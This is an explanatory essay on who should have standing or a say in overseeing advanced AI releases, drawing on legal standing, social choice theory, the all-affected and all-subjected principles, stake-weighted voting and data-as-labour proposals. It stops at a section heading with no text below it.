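# Who should have a say in the global oversight of advanced AI

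## What does it mean to have standing in AI oversight?

Oversight of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means setting rules for the most capable AI models, checking that their developers (the organisations that train them) follow those rules, and stopping or correcting developers that do not. Developers are few, and most are companies. Oversight is collective when several parties share these powers, so any proposal for collective oversight has to name the parties. A person or group has standing when a decision procedure must take their views or interests into account. They can have standing without having a say, which is actual power in the decision, such as a vote, a seat or a veto. A stakeholder is anyone with a recognised interest in the outcome, whether or not they have a say. Nearly everyone alive is a stakeholder in advanced AI by this definition. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya,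 Redman and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI systems already shape decisions for billions of people, from how financial risk is scored to what appears in a feed.

For now, very few people decide how developers build and release these systems. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no person directing each step. OpenAI wrote the scale, judged where the model fell on it, and decided who would get its strongest hacking functions first: a group of testers, as it had announced before the launch. Its competitor Anthropic can rewrite its own risk policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework". Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped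 a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research; one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. But GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose some directors, must approve a decision to go ahead when it rests partly on how little risk the model adds to what is already out there. Investors supply the money and usually have some influence over who sits on the board. Host states, whose laws apply to a developer or its computing centres, can restrict or forbid what the company wants to do.

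Suppose a developer has trained a model much more capable than any now available and wants to release it. The release will affect people everywhere, including those who never use the model. Who must be asked, and what may they decide?

### From the courtroom to the AI model

Standing was originally a legal term. In US federal courts, it means the right to bring a case, which is settled before any judge considers whether the complaint is sound. Writing for the Supreme Court in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), Justice Kavanaugh summarized the test with a question he took from an older colleague, "What's it to you?" Formally, plaintiffs must show that they have a real and personal injury that has already happened or is likely to happen soon, that the defendant caused or will cause it, and that a court ruling would probably remedy it. The plaintiffs in that case were doctors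 and medical associations opposed to abortion who wanted the US drug regulator to tighten its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. They neither prescribed nor took the drug. The Court ruled that they lacked standing because wanting to make a drug less available to other people does not give anyone the right to sue.

This rule makes it hard to sue over harms that many people share. The Federal Judicial Center's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2020), a short history of the 1992 case, describes how environmental groups challenged a regulation that freed US agencies working abroad from a duty to consult about endangered species. Two members had travelled to the habitats of crocodiles in Egypt and of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. They hoped to go back but had made no actual plans, so the Court found no imminent injury. It also refused to let people sue over a grievance that belongs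 to the public at large, and warned that plaintiffs face a much harder task when they complain about how the government regulates somebody else. But in 2007 the Court let Massachusetts sue over unregulated greenhouse gases, partly because a sovereign state has special interests in protecting its citizens and environment.

Under this test, most of the world would have no standing over the stronger model. Someone in Lima who fears that it will help criminals break into her bank shares that fear with millions of people. She has not yet been injured, and her complaint is that a foreign government has failed to restrain a foreign company. Kavanaugh explains that courts are this strict because the rule leaves many disputes to the political process, where people can weigh a wide range of interests. But there is no world legislature to handle this dispute.

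Economists borrowed the word for a looser purpose. A cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's gains and losses, and somebody has to decide whose to count. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts gave this too little thought, and listed foreigners and criminals among the awkward cases. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, say that most government agencies still offer analysts only vague or permissive advice on the matter.

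Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, applied the term to AI in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with a meaning close to the economists'. To have standing is to have one's ethical views included in the process that sets an AI system's ethics, without having to prove an injury. The idea extends readily to decisions about the system, such as whether to release it.

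### Three decisions that come before any vote

Baum argued that society has no single set of values, in response to many AI researchers' hope that developers could avoid imposing their own values by building systems that follow those of society as a whole. The values such a system follows depend on three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Any collective choice involves the same three decisions. An election gives standing to eligible voters, measures their views by ballot, and combines them under a counting rule. Baum (2024) observes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people in a market express their values by spending, so the rich can count for more.

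A driverless car shows why standing matters. Driving fast suits the passengers, while driving more slowly saves energy and spares everyone else some pollution. Mersky and Samaras, whose work Baum cites, found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed such a car. If the car learns how to drive from its passengers, only they have standing.

Suppose one passenger is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that watches her drive will learn to drive fast, while a car that asks her how people ought to drive will learn to drive with restraint. Either could be taken as her real view, so the result depends on the method. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future. The rates ranged from minus 6 per cent, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing.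 Much of the spread seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates.

Aggregation can settle the outcome even when everyone agrees on who the voters are and what they want. Baum illustrates this with a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Here it is with the stronger model as its subject and three invented voters:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
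|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Release to all | Approved users only | Hold back |
| Ben | Approved users only | Hold back | Release to all |
| Carl | Hold back | Release to all | Approved users only |

Carl dislikes the model, but he dislikes even more the thought of only a privileged few having it. In pairwise votes, releasing the model to everyone beats limiting it to approved users, limiting it to approved users beats holding it back, and holding it back beats releasing it to everyone, each by two votes to one. Because these majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting picks the result, as long as the voters follow their rankings. If the chair first puts release to everyone against approved users, and then puts the winner against holding back, the model stays in the laboratory. If the first vote is between approved users and holding back, the final vote releases the model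 to everyone. If it is between holding back and release to everyone, the final vote gives the model to approved users only.

Scholars of voting have mostly studied how to aggregate votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026), a survey of the growing literature on combining human feedback when training AI models, also focuses on aggregation. But even the best aggregation rule doesn't help people whose votes nobody collects.

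The process also cannot decide its own membership, because it does not exist until somebody has chosen the members, the method of asking them and the counting rule. Baum calls it circular to expect otherwise. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum adds that several ways of setting standing are ethically defensible, so a designer can work out which is most likely to produce the result he prefers and adopt it with a respectable reason. A developer that convened "the public" to judge its new model could do the same if it also chose who counted as the public.

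Some starting points can still be better than others. All-male electorates did widen the franchise, and people can judge a starting group by a standard from outside the process, such as who will bear the effects of the decision. Baum thinks designers need roughly this kind of standard anyway. But the argument does rule out a neutral starting point, and it means that whoever draws up the first list has to explain their choices.

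### A say, a data claim and being considered

Calls to "include" people in decisions about AI conflate different ways of giving them standing. Whittington and MacRae distinguish four: a person may take part in the decision, others may count her preferences, others may count her welfare if she cannot express preferences, or representatives she did not choose may speak for her. Only taking part guarantees her a say. In the other cases, someone else makes the decision and takes her into consideration.

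Consideration is valuable, and it is most of what infants and people not yet born can have. It is also easy to promise. When OpenAI promises that models like Astra will be deployed "for the benefit of all humanity", it offers people consideration but no vote. If the company is mistaken about what benefits people in Lima, the promise gives them no way to correct the mistake.

Ovadya and colleagues built a scale from 0 to 5 for how much say people have in decisions about AI. At level 0, the developer, or whoever else holds the authority, decides alone. At level 1, a democratic process produces advice, which the developer may or may not use. At level 2, the process produces a decision that takes effect by default, though the developer can amend or veto it on terms fixed beforehand. From level 3 upwards, the decision is binding. Level 4 adds an automatic trigger, so that a binding process starts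 whenever, for instance, a developer is about to deploy a new model. At level 5, the participants also control when and how such processes happen. Participants have standing at level 1, but they have real power over a model's release only from level 2 upwards.

A body's power does not depend on how well it represents people. Ovadya and colleagues place the Meta Oversight Board's rulings on individual social media posts at level 4, although Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative. The company's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only advise.

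A data claim is a person's enforceable right to consent to the use of data about her or made by her, to be paid for it, or to have it removed. A photographer whose pictures were used to train a model might win payment from the developer and still have no influence over whether the model is released. A farmer who has never put anything online has no data claim, though the model may change his life as much as hers. Of all the ways a person can count in AI oversight, a data claim is the closest to standing in court, because the injury is personal and the remedy is definite. That may make it easier to enforce than a general right to be heard, but it is also narrower because it covers only the holder's own data.

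### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Developers often promise to "democratise" AI, which causes further confusion because the word has several meanings. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four. Democratising use makes AI tools available to more people, as Stability AI did with its image generator Stable Diffusion. Democratising development lets more people help build the models, as when over a thousand volunteers around the world built the language model BLOOM. Democratising profits distributes the money from AI more widely. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind a company to give away a meaningful part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1 per cent of world economic output. Democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about AI's use, development and profits.

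The four can conflict. Few people have a use for an AI system that discovers drugs, and the same system can be used to find new poisons. A public that understood this might well vote to restrict the system, in which case democratic governance would make its use less democratic. Conversely, a developer in the running case could put the stronger model on every phone in the world for free without asking anyone.

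Seger and colleagues put governance first when the meanings conflict. They argue that wider access is good only so far as it fits the interests and values of the people it affects, and that democratic procedures are the way to find out whether it does. They suggest the term "broad accessibility" when a speaker means only that everyone should be able to get the product. They want governance to be legitimate, so that people have good reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it.

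A libertarian would object that adults should choose their own tools and that a majority has no business choosing for them. Ovadya and colleagues accept this for most uses of AI. They see a stronger moral case for sharing a decision when it harms or benefits third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort of a democratic procedure. Releasing a much stronger model plausibly meets all three conditions, and it is hard to reverse. Meta once limited the weights of its LLaMA model, the files needed to run it, to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues recount that the weights leaked onto the open internet a week later. Anyone who is to have a say over such a release therefore needs to have it beforehand.

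Six groups have a plausible claim to a say in AI oversight. People with data claims supplied some of the material used to train the model. Governments make law and speak for whole populations, some of which never chose them. Voters could decide for themselves in a ballot, and people chosen by lot could study the question on behalf of everyone else. Investors could lose their money. Organisations, including rival companies, charities and trade unions, bring expertise and their own members. The groups overlap, since one person may vote, own shares through a pension fund and have written posts that went into the training data. The groups also need not hold the same power. For example, investors might keep control of the budget while an assembly chosen by lot sets the safety threshold the model must meet before release.

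## What could give someone a right to a say?

These groups claim a say on different grounds. Some of their members supplied data or money, or know how the models work. Others belong to a self-governing people that hosts leading developers, or would have to obey any new rules. The woman in Lima who worries about her bank can claim a say only because the model may change her life.

Philosophers of democracy have focused mostly on two possible grounds. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a rule binds should have a say in it. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), calls these the front-runners and adds a third principle, which gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties.

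### The boundary problem

A vote cannot choose its own voters, as Baum pointed out, and an earlier vote to choose them would need voters too. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. In a pioneering 1983 article, Frederick Whelan concluded that democracy cannot settle who belongs to a group, because it is a way for a group to make decisions and so presupposes the group. Dahl came to much the same view.

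The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), gives the example of Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while voters in Great Britain were represented only by their government. A unionist might have preferred a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, which an Irish nationalist would have called gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, but a vote could not settle their disagreement because it is about who should vote.

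Arrhenius thinks Whelan and Dahl gave up too soon. "Democracy" can mean a practical method, such as majority voting, or an ideal about how to share power fairly. The ideal, rather than the method, should determine who the members are, and it doesn't need a vote to be correct. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but they don't use that goal to define well-being. Arrhenius argues that we should likewise use argument and evidence to determine who has something at stake in a decision.

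This seems to solve the logical puzzle, but a political one remains. Somebody must have the authority to announce the answer, and other people must accept it. Arrhenius grants that reasonable people will disagree about what counts as being affected. He adds that a vote on that question should ideally include everyone, which is impossible in practice.

### Being affected

Dahl's starting point in 1970 was the all-affected principle, at least for governments. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. Arrhenius supports it with the case of Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament, while Danes had hardly any influence over it, although all of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of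 the reactor. Most of the world is in roughly the same position as the Danes when an American developer releases a model able to break into banks.

If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, it is hard to know where to stop. Dahl recalled a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. The philosopher Robert Goodin later made a serious argument for this idea. He reasoned that whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and nobody knows that before the vote, so a fair list of voters has to include everyone whom any option might affect. People can also propose new options during the debate, and each one may add more people, until the list includes everyone. Goodin accepted this conclusion and proposed that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives,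 on every decision that might affect them. The Oxford political theorist David Miller treated the same reasoning as an objection to the principle.

Arrhenius replies with an example in which group X gains 10 units of benefit from one policy and 5 from another, while group Y loses 10 under the first and nothing under the second. Miller would say that the second policy leaves Y unaffected, so whether Y should have a vote depends on which policy wins. Arrhenius instead compares the two policies. Y has 10 units at stake whichever one wins, so Y should have a vote. People whose interests are at stake only in some other choice have no claim to a say in this one. If the effects are uncertain, people's influence should shrink as the probability that they are affected falls.

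Scaling people's influence to the risk they face brings the list back to a sensible size for most decisions. People in the far north of Sweden, for example, need little say over Stockholm's buses. It does much less to shorten the list for the stronger model, since a criminal who gets hold of it can attack a bank anywhere. It also requires an estimate of the risk, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Angell and Huseby (2020) note in *The All Affected Principle* that any complete version of the principle has to say whether it covers people whom a decision actually, probably or only possibly affects. Those groups could be very different for an untested model.

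Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, also objects that having a large stake in a decision doesn't always entitle someone to help make it. A job applicant has a large stake in the selection committee's decision, but nobody thinks she should sit on the committee, only that it should consider her fairly. The same goes for the employees of companies that bid for a government contract. A rival AI company would gain a lot if the developer had to hold its new model back, and this looks like a reason to keep the rival off the panel. Miller also points out that a vote may do little for the people who receive it. A minority can join an electorate and lose every vote, and in the worst case its arrival may harden the majority against it.

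Defenders of the principle answer that influence need not mean a vote. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them, but surely the five should not vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius agrees, and says that her interest is strong enough to give her a veto, while the suitors may influence her by sending poems. Fung and Gray also count a right to speak at a public meeting as influence. They even count a duty on decision-makers to review how their choice affects others.

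This flexibility answers Nozick's objection to the principle, but it also weakens the principle. If a duty to review the effects is enough, a developer could satisfy it by publishing a careful impact assessment and then doing what it had already planned. The woman in Lima would have standing but no say in the decision. Because this release is so large and hard to reverse, being affected by it gives her a strong claim to have her interests considered. Showing that only a share of the power would protect her requires a further argument.

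### Being bound by the rules

The all-subjected principle provides such an argument for a smaller group. In 1989 Dahl wrote that the electorate of an association should include all adults subject to its binding decisions. Miller explains why being subject to decisions matters more than merely being affected by them. A government makes people follow a body of laws and threatens them with force if they refuse. Those laws make some ways of life possible for them and rule out others. Anyone who lives under such power risks domination, and a vote gives some protection against it.

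Neither US rules for AI developers nor the model itself requires the woman in Lima to do anything. On Miller's view she is owed consideration, and perhaps a hearing, but the argument from subjection gives her no vote. The argument has an odd result for a new oversight body, whose rules would bind developers most directly. Read literally, it gives these companies the best claim to a vote on their own regulation and gives no claim to people who merely live with the results. A defender could reply that a treaty also binds the states that sign it, and through them their citizens. That would extend the claim to much of the world, but not to people in states that refuse to sign.

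Critics doubt that the principle is narrow even for ordinary laws. Arrhenius points out that anyone who travelled to South Africa and broke its law could be prosecuted, so in a sense South African law already binds everyone. Goodin adds that states now outlaw terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they happen. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state's border controls coerce the foreigners they keep out, and so give them a claim to a say in those controls. Miller answers that a threat most people have never heard of does not shape their lives. Where states do reach too far, he would rather they stop than give the whole world a vote in their elections.

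Governments can also use AI to exercise power over people. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which was meant to detect mistaken welfare payments. The government had to cancel 400,000 debts it had wrongly issued. In the Netherlands, an algorithm pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty by mistakenly demanding that they repay child benefits. Because these people were subject to their government's power, the all-subjected principle explains well why they should have a say in how it uses such systems, but the principle gives them no say over a foreign company that supplies one.

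Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the all-subjected principle has serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, so that being bound by a law would count as an especially weighty way of being affected. Miller, by contrast, thinks both principles focus too much on who gets to vote and neglect where a body's decisions apply and which issues it may decide. Oxford City Council, for example, may decide about rubbish collection but not about health services, and nobody finds this undemocratic.

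A body overseeing AI could include the whole world and decide very little, for instance only whether models above some level of danger may be released. Schools could still choose how to use chatbots.

### Belonging to a people, and knowing the subject

Miller wants political units whose members are likely to treat one another as equals and feel some solidarity, and he thinks existing states often qualify. This is the best argument for leaving AI oversight to national democracies, which have courts, parties and a habit of accepting election defeats peacefully, all of which a world electorate lacks.

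A people can govern itself well and still harm outsiders. Arrhenius imagines a US referendum on where to hold a nuclear test. Fallout from a test in Nevada would harm Americans, while the wind would carry fallout from a test near the southern border to Mexico. Most voters choose the border. A host state's voters could similarly approve a model that brings them jobs and tax revenue while most of its victims live abroad. Belonging to a people gives someone a good claim to a say in that people's affairs, but it is hard to see how this claim could extend to risks that they impose on others.

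An older alternative to equal votes is to give more say to people with expertise. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people because he thought they understood public questions better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They argue that experts may know better than others whether a policy will work, but that this gives them no right to represent other people's interests and no particular inclination to advance those interests. Experts may well have more influence than others in the discussion, provided they earn it by giving reasons that persuade voters.

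Arrhenius mentions one exception, which is that when the purpose of a vote is to find the right answer, it makes sense to include people who are more likely than chance to get it right. This exception covers whether the stronger model can break into a bank, which security testers should probably answer, but not how much risk of a break-in is acceptable in return for cheaper medicines.

### Power in proportion to stakes

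Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, rather than equal power. A person's stake is how much difference the options make to how well their life goes. Someone with no stake would get no vote, and equal votes would suit decisions where stakes are roughly equal, as the two think they are in a national election.

Suppose 100 people must choose between releasing the stronger model now and waiting a year so that hospitals can repair their software. Sixty would each gain 1 unit from an immediate release. The other forty depend on vulnerable hospitals and would each lose 3 units from it. If each person has one vote, release wins 60 to 40. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, waiting wins 120 to 60.

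Weighted voting can also remove the cycle that trapped Ana, Ben and Carl. Here are their earlier rankings, with made-up numbers for how well each option would serve them:

| Voter | Release to all | Approved users only | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Carl | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 11 |

Each voter's weight in a contest between two options is the gap between that voter's numbers for the two. In the vote between release to all and approved users only, Ana has a weight of 1, Carl 2 and Ben 10, so approved users only wins by 10 to 3. It also beats holding back, by 4 to 3, and holding back beats release to all by 9 to 3. This removes the cycle, so the chair can no longer pick the winner by choosing the order of the votes. No cycle can arise when each weight equals a stake and people vote for their own interests, because the option with the larger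 total then wins every contest.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version. Let *I* be how well an option serves a person's interests, and let *f* be a function that rises more slowly as *I* grows. A person's weight between options *x* and *y* is |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|, and the vote ranks the options by the sum of *f*(*I*) over everyone. The shape of *f* gives priority to people who are badly off. If *f* is the square root, for example, a poor person whose *I* would go from 1 to 4 has the same weight as a rich person whose *I* would go from 81 to 100.

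One objection to basing people's say on their stakes is that somebody has to decide how large each stake is. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that this requires a theory of justice, because strong feelings alone do not create a stake and money is a poor measure of one. Arrhenius doubts that well-being is the right measure, because you should not get power over your neighbour's reading habits just because they make you miserable. A second objection is that anyone who could measure the stakes would already know the best decision and could skip the vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer.

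With advanced AI, people disagree even about how large each person's stake is. Someone who thinks of the new model as a better search engine will give the hospital patients a small stake, while someone who thinks it might kill everyone will give every person alive an enormous and nearly equal stake, and so arrive at one person, one vote for the whole planet. Whoever sets the weights has therefore taken a position on how dangerous the model is, which is much of what the voters were supposed to decide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer proportionality as a general guideline, and it is still useful as one because it can show that an arrangement is badly wrong, as when people with almost nothing at stake outvote those who could lose their lives.

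### From principles to the governance of AI

With Tallberg and colleagues, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, two political scientists at Stockholm University, ask what it would take for the global governance of AI to be at least minimally democratic and fair. They distinguish the procedure for making rules from the rules' results. Rules made in a closed meeting would fall short on procedure even if the outcome were fair, and an open procedure can still produce unjust rules.

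Tallberg and colleagues' map of the field shows why the boundary problem is worse in global AI governance than in a single state. Between 2015 and 2021, international organisations launched 166 initiatives to govern AI and national authorities launched 154. No central institution had authority over these overlapping efforts. A person may therefore have a vote in one place while the rule that matters to her is made in another. Tallberg and colleagues present this as a research agenda and leave open who the electorate should be.

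In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that every individual and community affected by AI has a right to help govern it. They give four arguments. The first is democratic legitimacy, because AI influences who gets a loan or a university place, and people should have input into decisions that affect the public. The second is social justice, because models that generalise from large datasets can miss or misrepresent minorities. The third is epistemic autonomy, people's ability to form their own view of what is true or valuable, which a few companies could weaken by controlling the systems that filter information. The fourth is that society as a whole produces the data and should therefore manage it collectively.

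The first argument restates the all-affected principle and has the same problems. The second and third give developers strong reasons to respect minorities and to avoid narrowing what people think. A company could do both without giving anyone a vote, though Mushkani and colleagues would reasonably ask why anyone should trust it to. The fourth is based on contribution, so it gives people who contributed nothing little claim to a say.

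They also review nine participatory projects. In one, WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations together designed an algorithm for allocating donations. In tests on past data, the algorithm gave organisations serving poor areas with little access to food higher priority than human decision-makers had. This is encouraging evidence about a local tool whose users know the area's needs. None of the projects gave the public control over whether a developer releases its most capable model.

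Some opponents would rely on competition and consumer choice. Others prefer strong state regulation because they think citizens' bodies may lack expertise or favour local prejudices. Mushkani and colleagues reply that consumer choice neglects people with little money, and that local participation can supplement state regulation. They would let communities set the goals in fields such as healthcare and aviation, while specialists handle the technical limits. They admit that participation can be a token exercise and that it is unclear who would pay for it.

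### Children, future people and animals

All these grounds apply most easily to adults who can speak for themselves. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, as Baum notes, and elections routinely exclude them. Their exclusion can skew the result, since young people differ from their elders on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. An AI system that learned its values only from adults would be skewed in the same way.

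Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend an age limit as an imperfect but public test of competence. It carries little stigma, because every adult was once below it. But children still have a stake in decisions, so somebody else should exercise their share of power as a trustee. Parents are the natural candidates. They know what their child needs this year, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that they have any special insight into the child's long-term political interests. They would make the whole electorate responsible for representing children, rather than give parents extra votes. This is a weak safeguard for AI, because the children who will live longest with the effects of a model released today would depend on adults who may care more about having it at work next week.

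Future people cannot complain to those who made the decision. Baum observes that people typically value future generations less than the present one, and some theorists hold that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its current members. Yet the Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber everyone now alive. If their proxies had one vote for each of them, the living would never win, but the living could ignore proxies who had only one seat on a committee of twenty. Nobody can ask future people which arrangement they prefer, or check whether a proxy has understood them. A proxy with a duty to speak and a power to delay seems more defensible than one with billions of votes, because it would do less damage if it were mistaken.

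Animals exist now, and researchers can observe their behaviour and scan their brains, but the results are hard to interpret. Baum considers robots that manage a farm. If they learn their values only from people, they may continue the present treatment of livestock, or make it worse by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy with the animals. If they also learn from the livestock, they may find kinder ways to run the farm, or conclude that they should release the animals. A designer who has no idea what it is like to be a cow has to choose how to interpret its wishes, so the proxy's own opinions can easily be mistaken for the animal's.

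### Should AI systems count?

The first argument for including AI systems is that if people count because of certain abilities, a machine with the same abilities should count too. Baum cites the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, who proposed three tests for legal standing: complex interaction with others, self-consciousness, and an ability to pursue the good of a group. Hubbard thought that denying standing to a machine that passed them would go against the egalitarian foundations of democratic society. Baum adds that the bar for having one's values considered should be lower than the bar for legal standing, since it doesn't require the ability to function in a court.

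The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds the opposite view, that people should not build machines that would deserve standing. He wants machines to remain tools, inferior by design and without rights. Baum worries that the machines people would have to give up might be among the most useful.

Another objection is that legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility. If the stronger model were a legal person and emptied a bank, its developer could try to blame the model. This is a good reason to keep liability with people, but it does not settle whether a machine could have interests that deserve consideration, since the law can protect animals from cruelty without making them legal persons.

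Giving AI systems a vote raises a problem that giving animals one does not. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software, so AI voters could soon outnumber human ones. Baum finds it uncomfortable to exclude them for this reason alone, and compares it to South Africa under apartheid, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority it feared would outvote it. The comparison seems to fail in one important respect, because a developer creates its models and has a great deal of influence over what they say they want, while white South Africans did not create black South Africans or choose their opinions. If each copy had a vote, the developer could in effect vote as often as it liked. That is reason enough to deny AI systems a say for now, even for someone who thinks that their interests may count and that a human trustee should speak for them.

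### Changing who counts and what they think

Copying voters is one example of a wider danger, which is that someone could manipulate an AI system designed to follow the combined values of society. In his 2024 paper, Baum considers how someone could skew those values toward his own preferences. A designer can bias the rule for combining them by giving standing only to allies or by asking people loaded questions. Even if the rule is fair, others can skew the result by changing the population it applies to.

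Baum's starkest example involves two countries. One spends its money on AI research and builds a powerful system that follows the values of everyone alive. The other spends its money on weapons and kills everyone in the first country. The system then follows the killers' values, as its designers specified. Past violence has a similar effect. Without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, he argues, they would be a larger share of humanity today, and humanity's combined values would probably give more weight to nature and future generations. Nonviolent ways of excluding people include telling opponents the wrong polling day and refusing employees time off to vote.

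People can also shift the result by changing voters' minds rather than changing who votes. Baum uses "manipulation" for anything that shifts the result in the direction someone wants, so the term covers teaching ethics and open debate as well as disinformation and forced assimilation. He therefore needs a way to tell good influence from bad. The campaign for women's suffrage changed who counted, and he thinks the change was good because an electorate of women and men is better. The rule of counting everyone alive gives no basis for that judgement, or even for condemning the massacre, because the dead no longer count.

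In a world vote on releasing the stronger model, the developer could influence the result without changing who can vote. Many voters would probably ask a chatbot how the release would affect them, and that chatbot might well be the developer's own.

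## Does supplying data give a person a claim over the AI built from it?

The woman in Lima may have another complaint if the stronger model learned from something she wrote online, such as a restaurant review or an explanation to a stranger of how to renew a passport. This claim would rest on her contribution to the model, so she could make it even if the model never harmed her. Under the all-affected and all-subjected principles, her claim would depend on what a model or a rule may do to her.

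### People as co-producers

Developers train a language model to predict how text written by people continues. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argues in USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down* that we should think of such a model as a new way for people to collaborate rather than as a new creature. For example, a programmer who asks a model for routine code is using the work of many programmers who wrote similar code before her. Lanier accepts that the two descriptions are technically equivalent, but his makes it obvious that a vast number of people helped produce the model, though hardly any of them agreed to.

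A developer can reply that text does nothing until engineers and expensive computers process it. *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (Henderson and Prewitt, 2023), a report for the RadicalxChange Foundation, which campaigns for collective control of data, responds by comparing AI to hydroelectric power. Human relationships are the river, recorded data are the dam, and the algorithms and chips are the turbine. The turbine is useless without water, but generating power also requires the turbine, so the comparison supports giving contributors a share of the benefits rather than all of them.

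One objection to such a claim is that human authors also learn by reading, and they don't owe payment to the writers they learned from. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, reply that a model recombines past work on a scale no human learner could match, and that the results can compete with the originals. They cite reports that fewer people visit the original websites once a chatbot has answered their question. They also point out that OpenAI's terms of service forbid other developers to train on its models' outputs. This suggests that the company doesn't consider text free to use just because a model could learn from it.

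### Pay, consent or a vote

The best-known proposal is to treat data as labour. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) object that companies treat user data as capital that the companies created by watching willing people. This neglects the users' part in producing the data, gives them little reason to produce better data, and distributes the gains unequally. Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, who co-wrote the paper, argue in a Brookings Institution summary of the same title that the market has not corrected this because the big platforms are monopsonists, buyers with so few competitors that they can keep the price of data low. The proposed remedies come from the history of work and include unions that could call a data strike and perhaps a minimum data wage.

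Labour law protects workers largely because employers have the stronger bargaining position, and platforms have the same advantage over their users, even if tagging a friend in a photograph may not seem like work. The analogy with labour mainly supports pay and a collective power to refuse to supply data. It gives weaker support to a vote on what the developer does, since workers in a car factory have a right to wages but don't usually decide which cars to build. German law does give employees of large companies up to half the seats on the supervisory board, so labour can be a basis for a say, but that took a separate political decision about how to run companies.

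Treating data as property would give each person a right to exclude others from using it. A developer would need the consent of the woman in Lima to use her restaurant review, and would have to pay what she asked. But once she had sold the review, she would have no say in the AI built from it.

Lanier and Weyl's later idea, data dignity, adds recognition and decent working conditions to fair pay, according to *Community by Design* (2025). One person can hardly negotiate with a technology giant, so an organisation would bargain on people's behalf. *Community by Design* lists several names for such an organisation, including data union, data trust and data cooperative. Lanier and Weyl called theirs a "mediator of individual data" in a 2018 article for *Harvard Business Review*. *Introducing Mediators of Individual Data*, by the blogger mada, quotes their eight principles for it. Under these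 principles, a mediator would have a legal duty to act in its members' interests, could license their data but never sell it permanently, and would have to spare them choices too complicated to understand. The blogger likes the aim but fears that the idea would turn every online activity into a paid service.

Members of such a body might also get a vote. *Data Unions*, a law-review note, proposes elected organisations that negotiate with platforms over how data may be used. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes a hypothetical law under which members vote directly or through delegates, and can leave for a rival coalition. In both cases, people would vote on their own side's bargaining position. They would have a say in the release of the stronger model only if their union negotiated one with the developer.

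### When one person's data describe another

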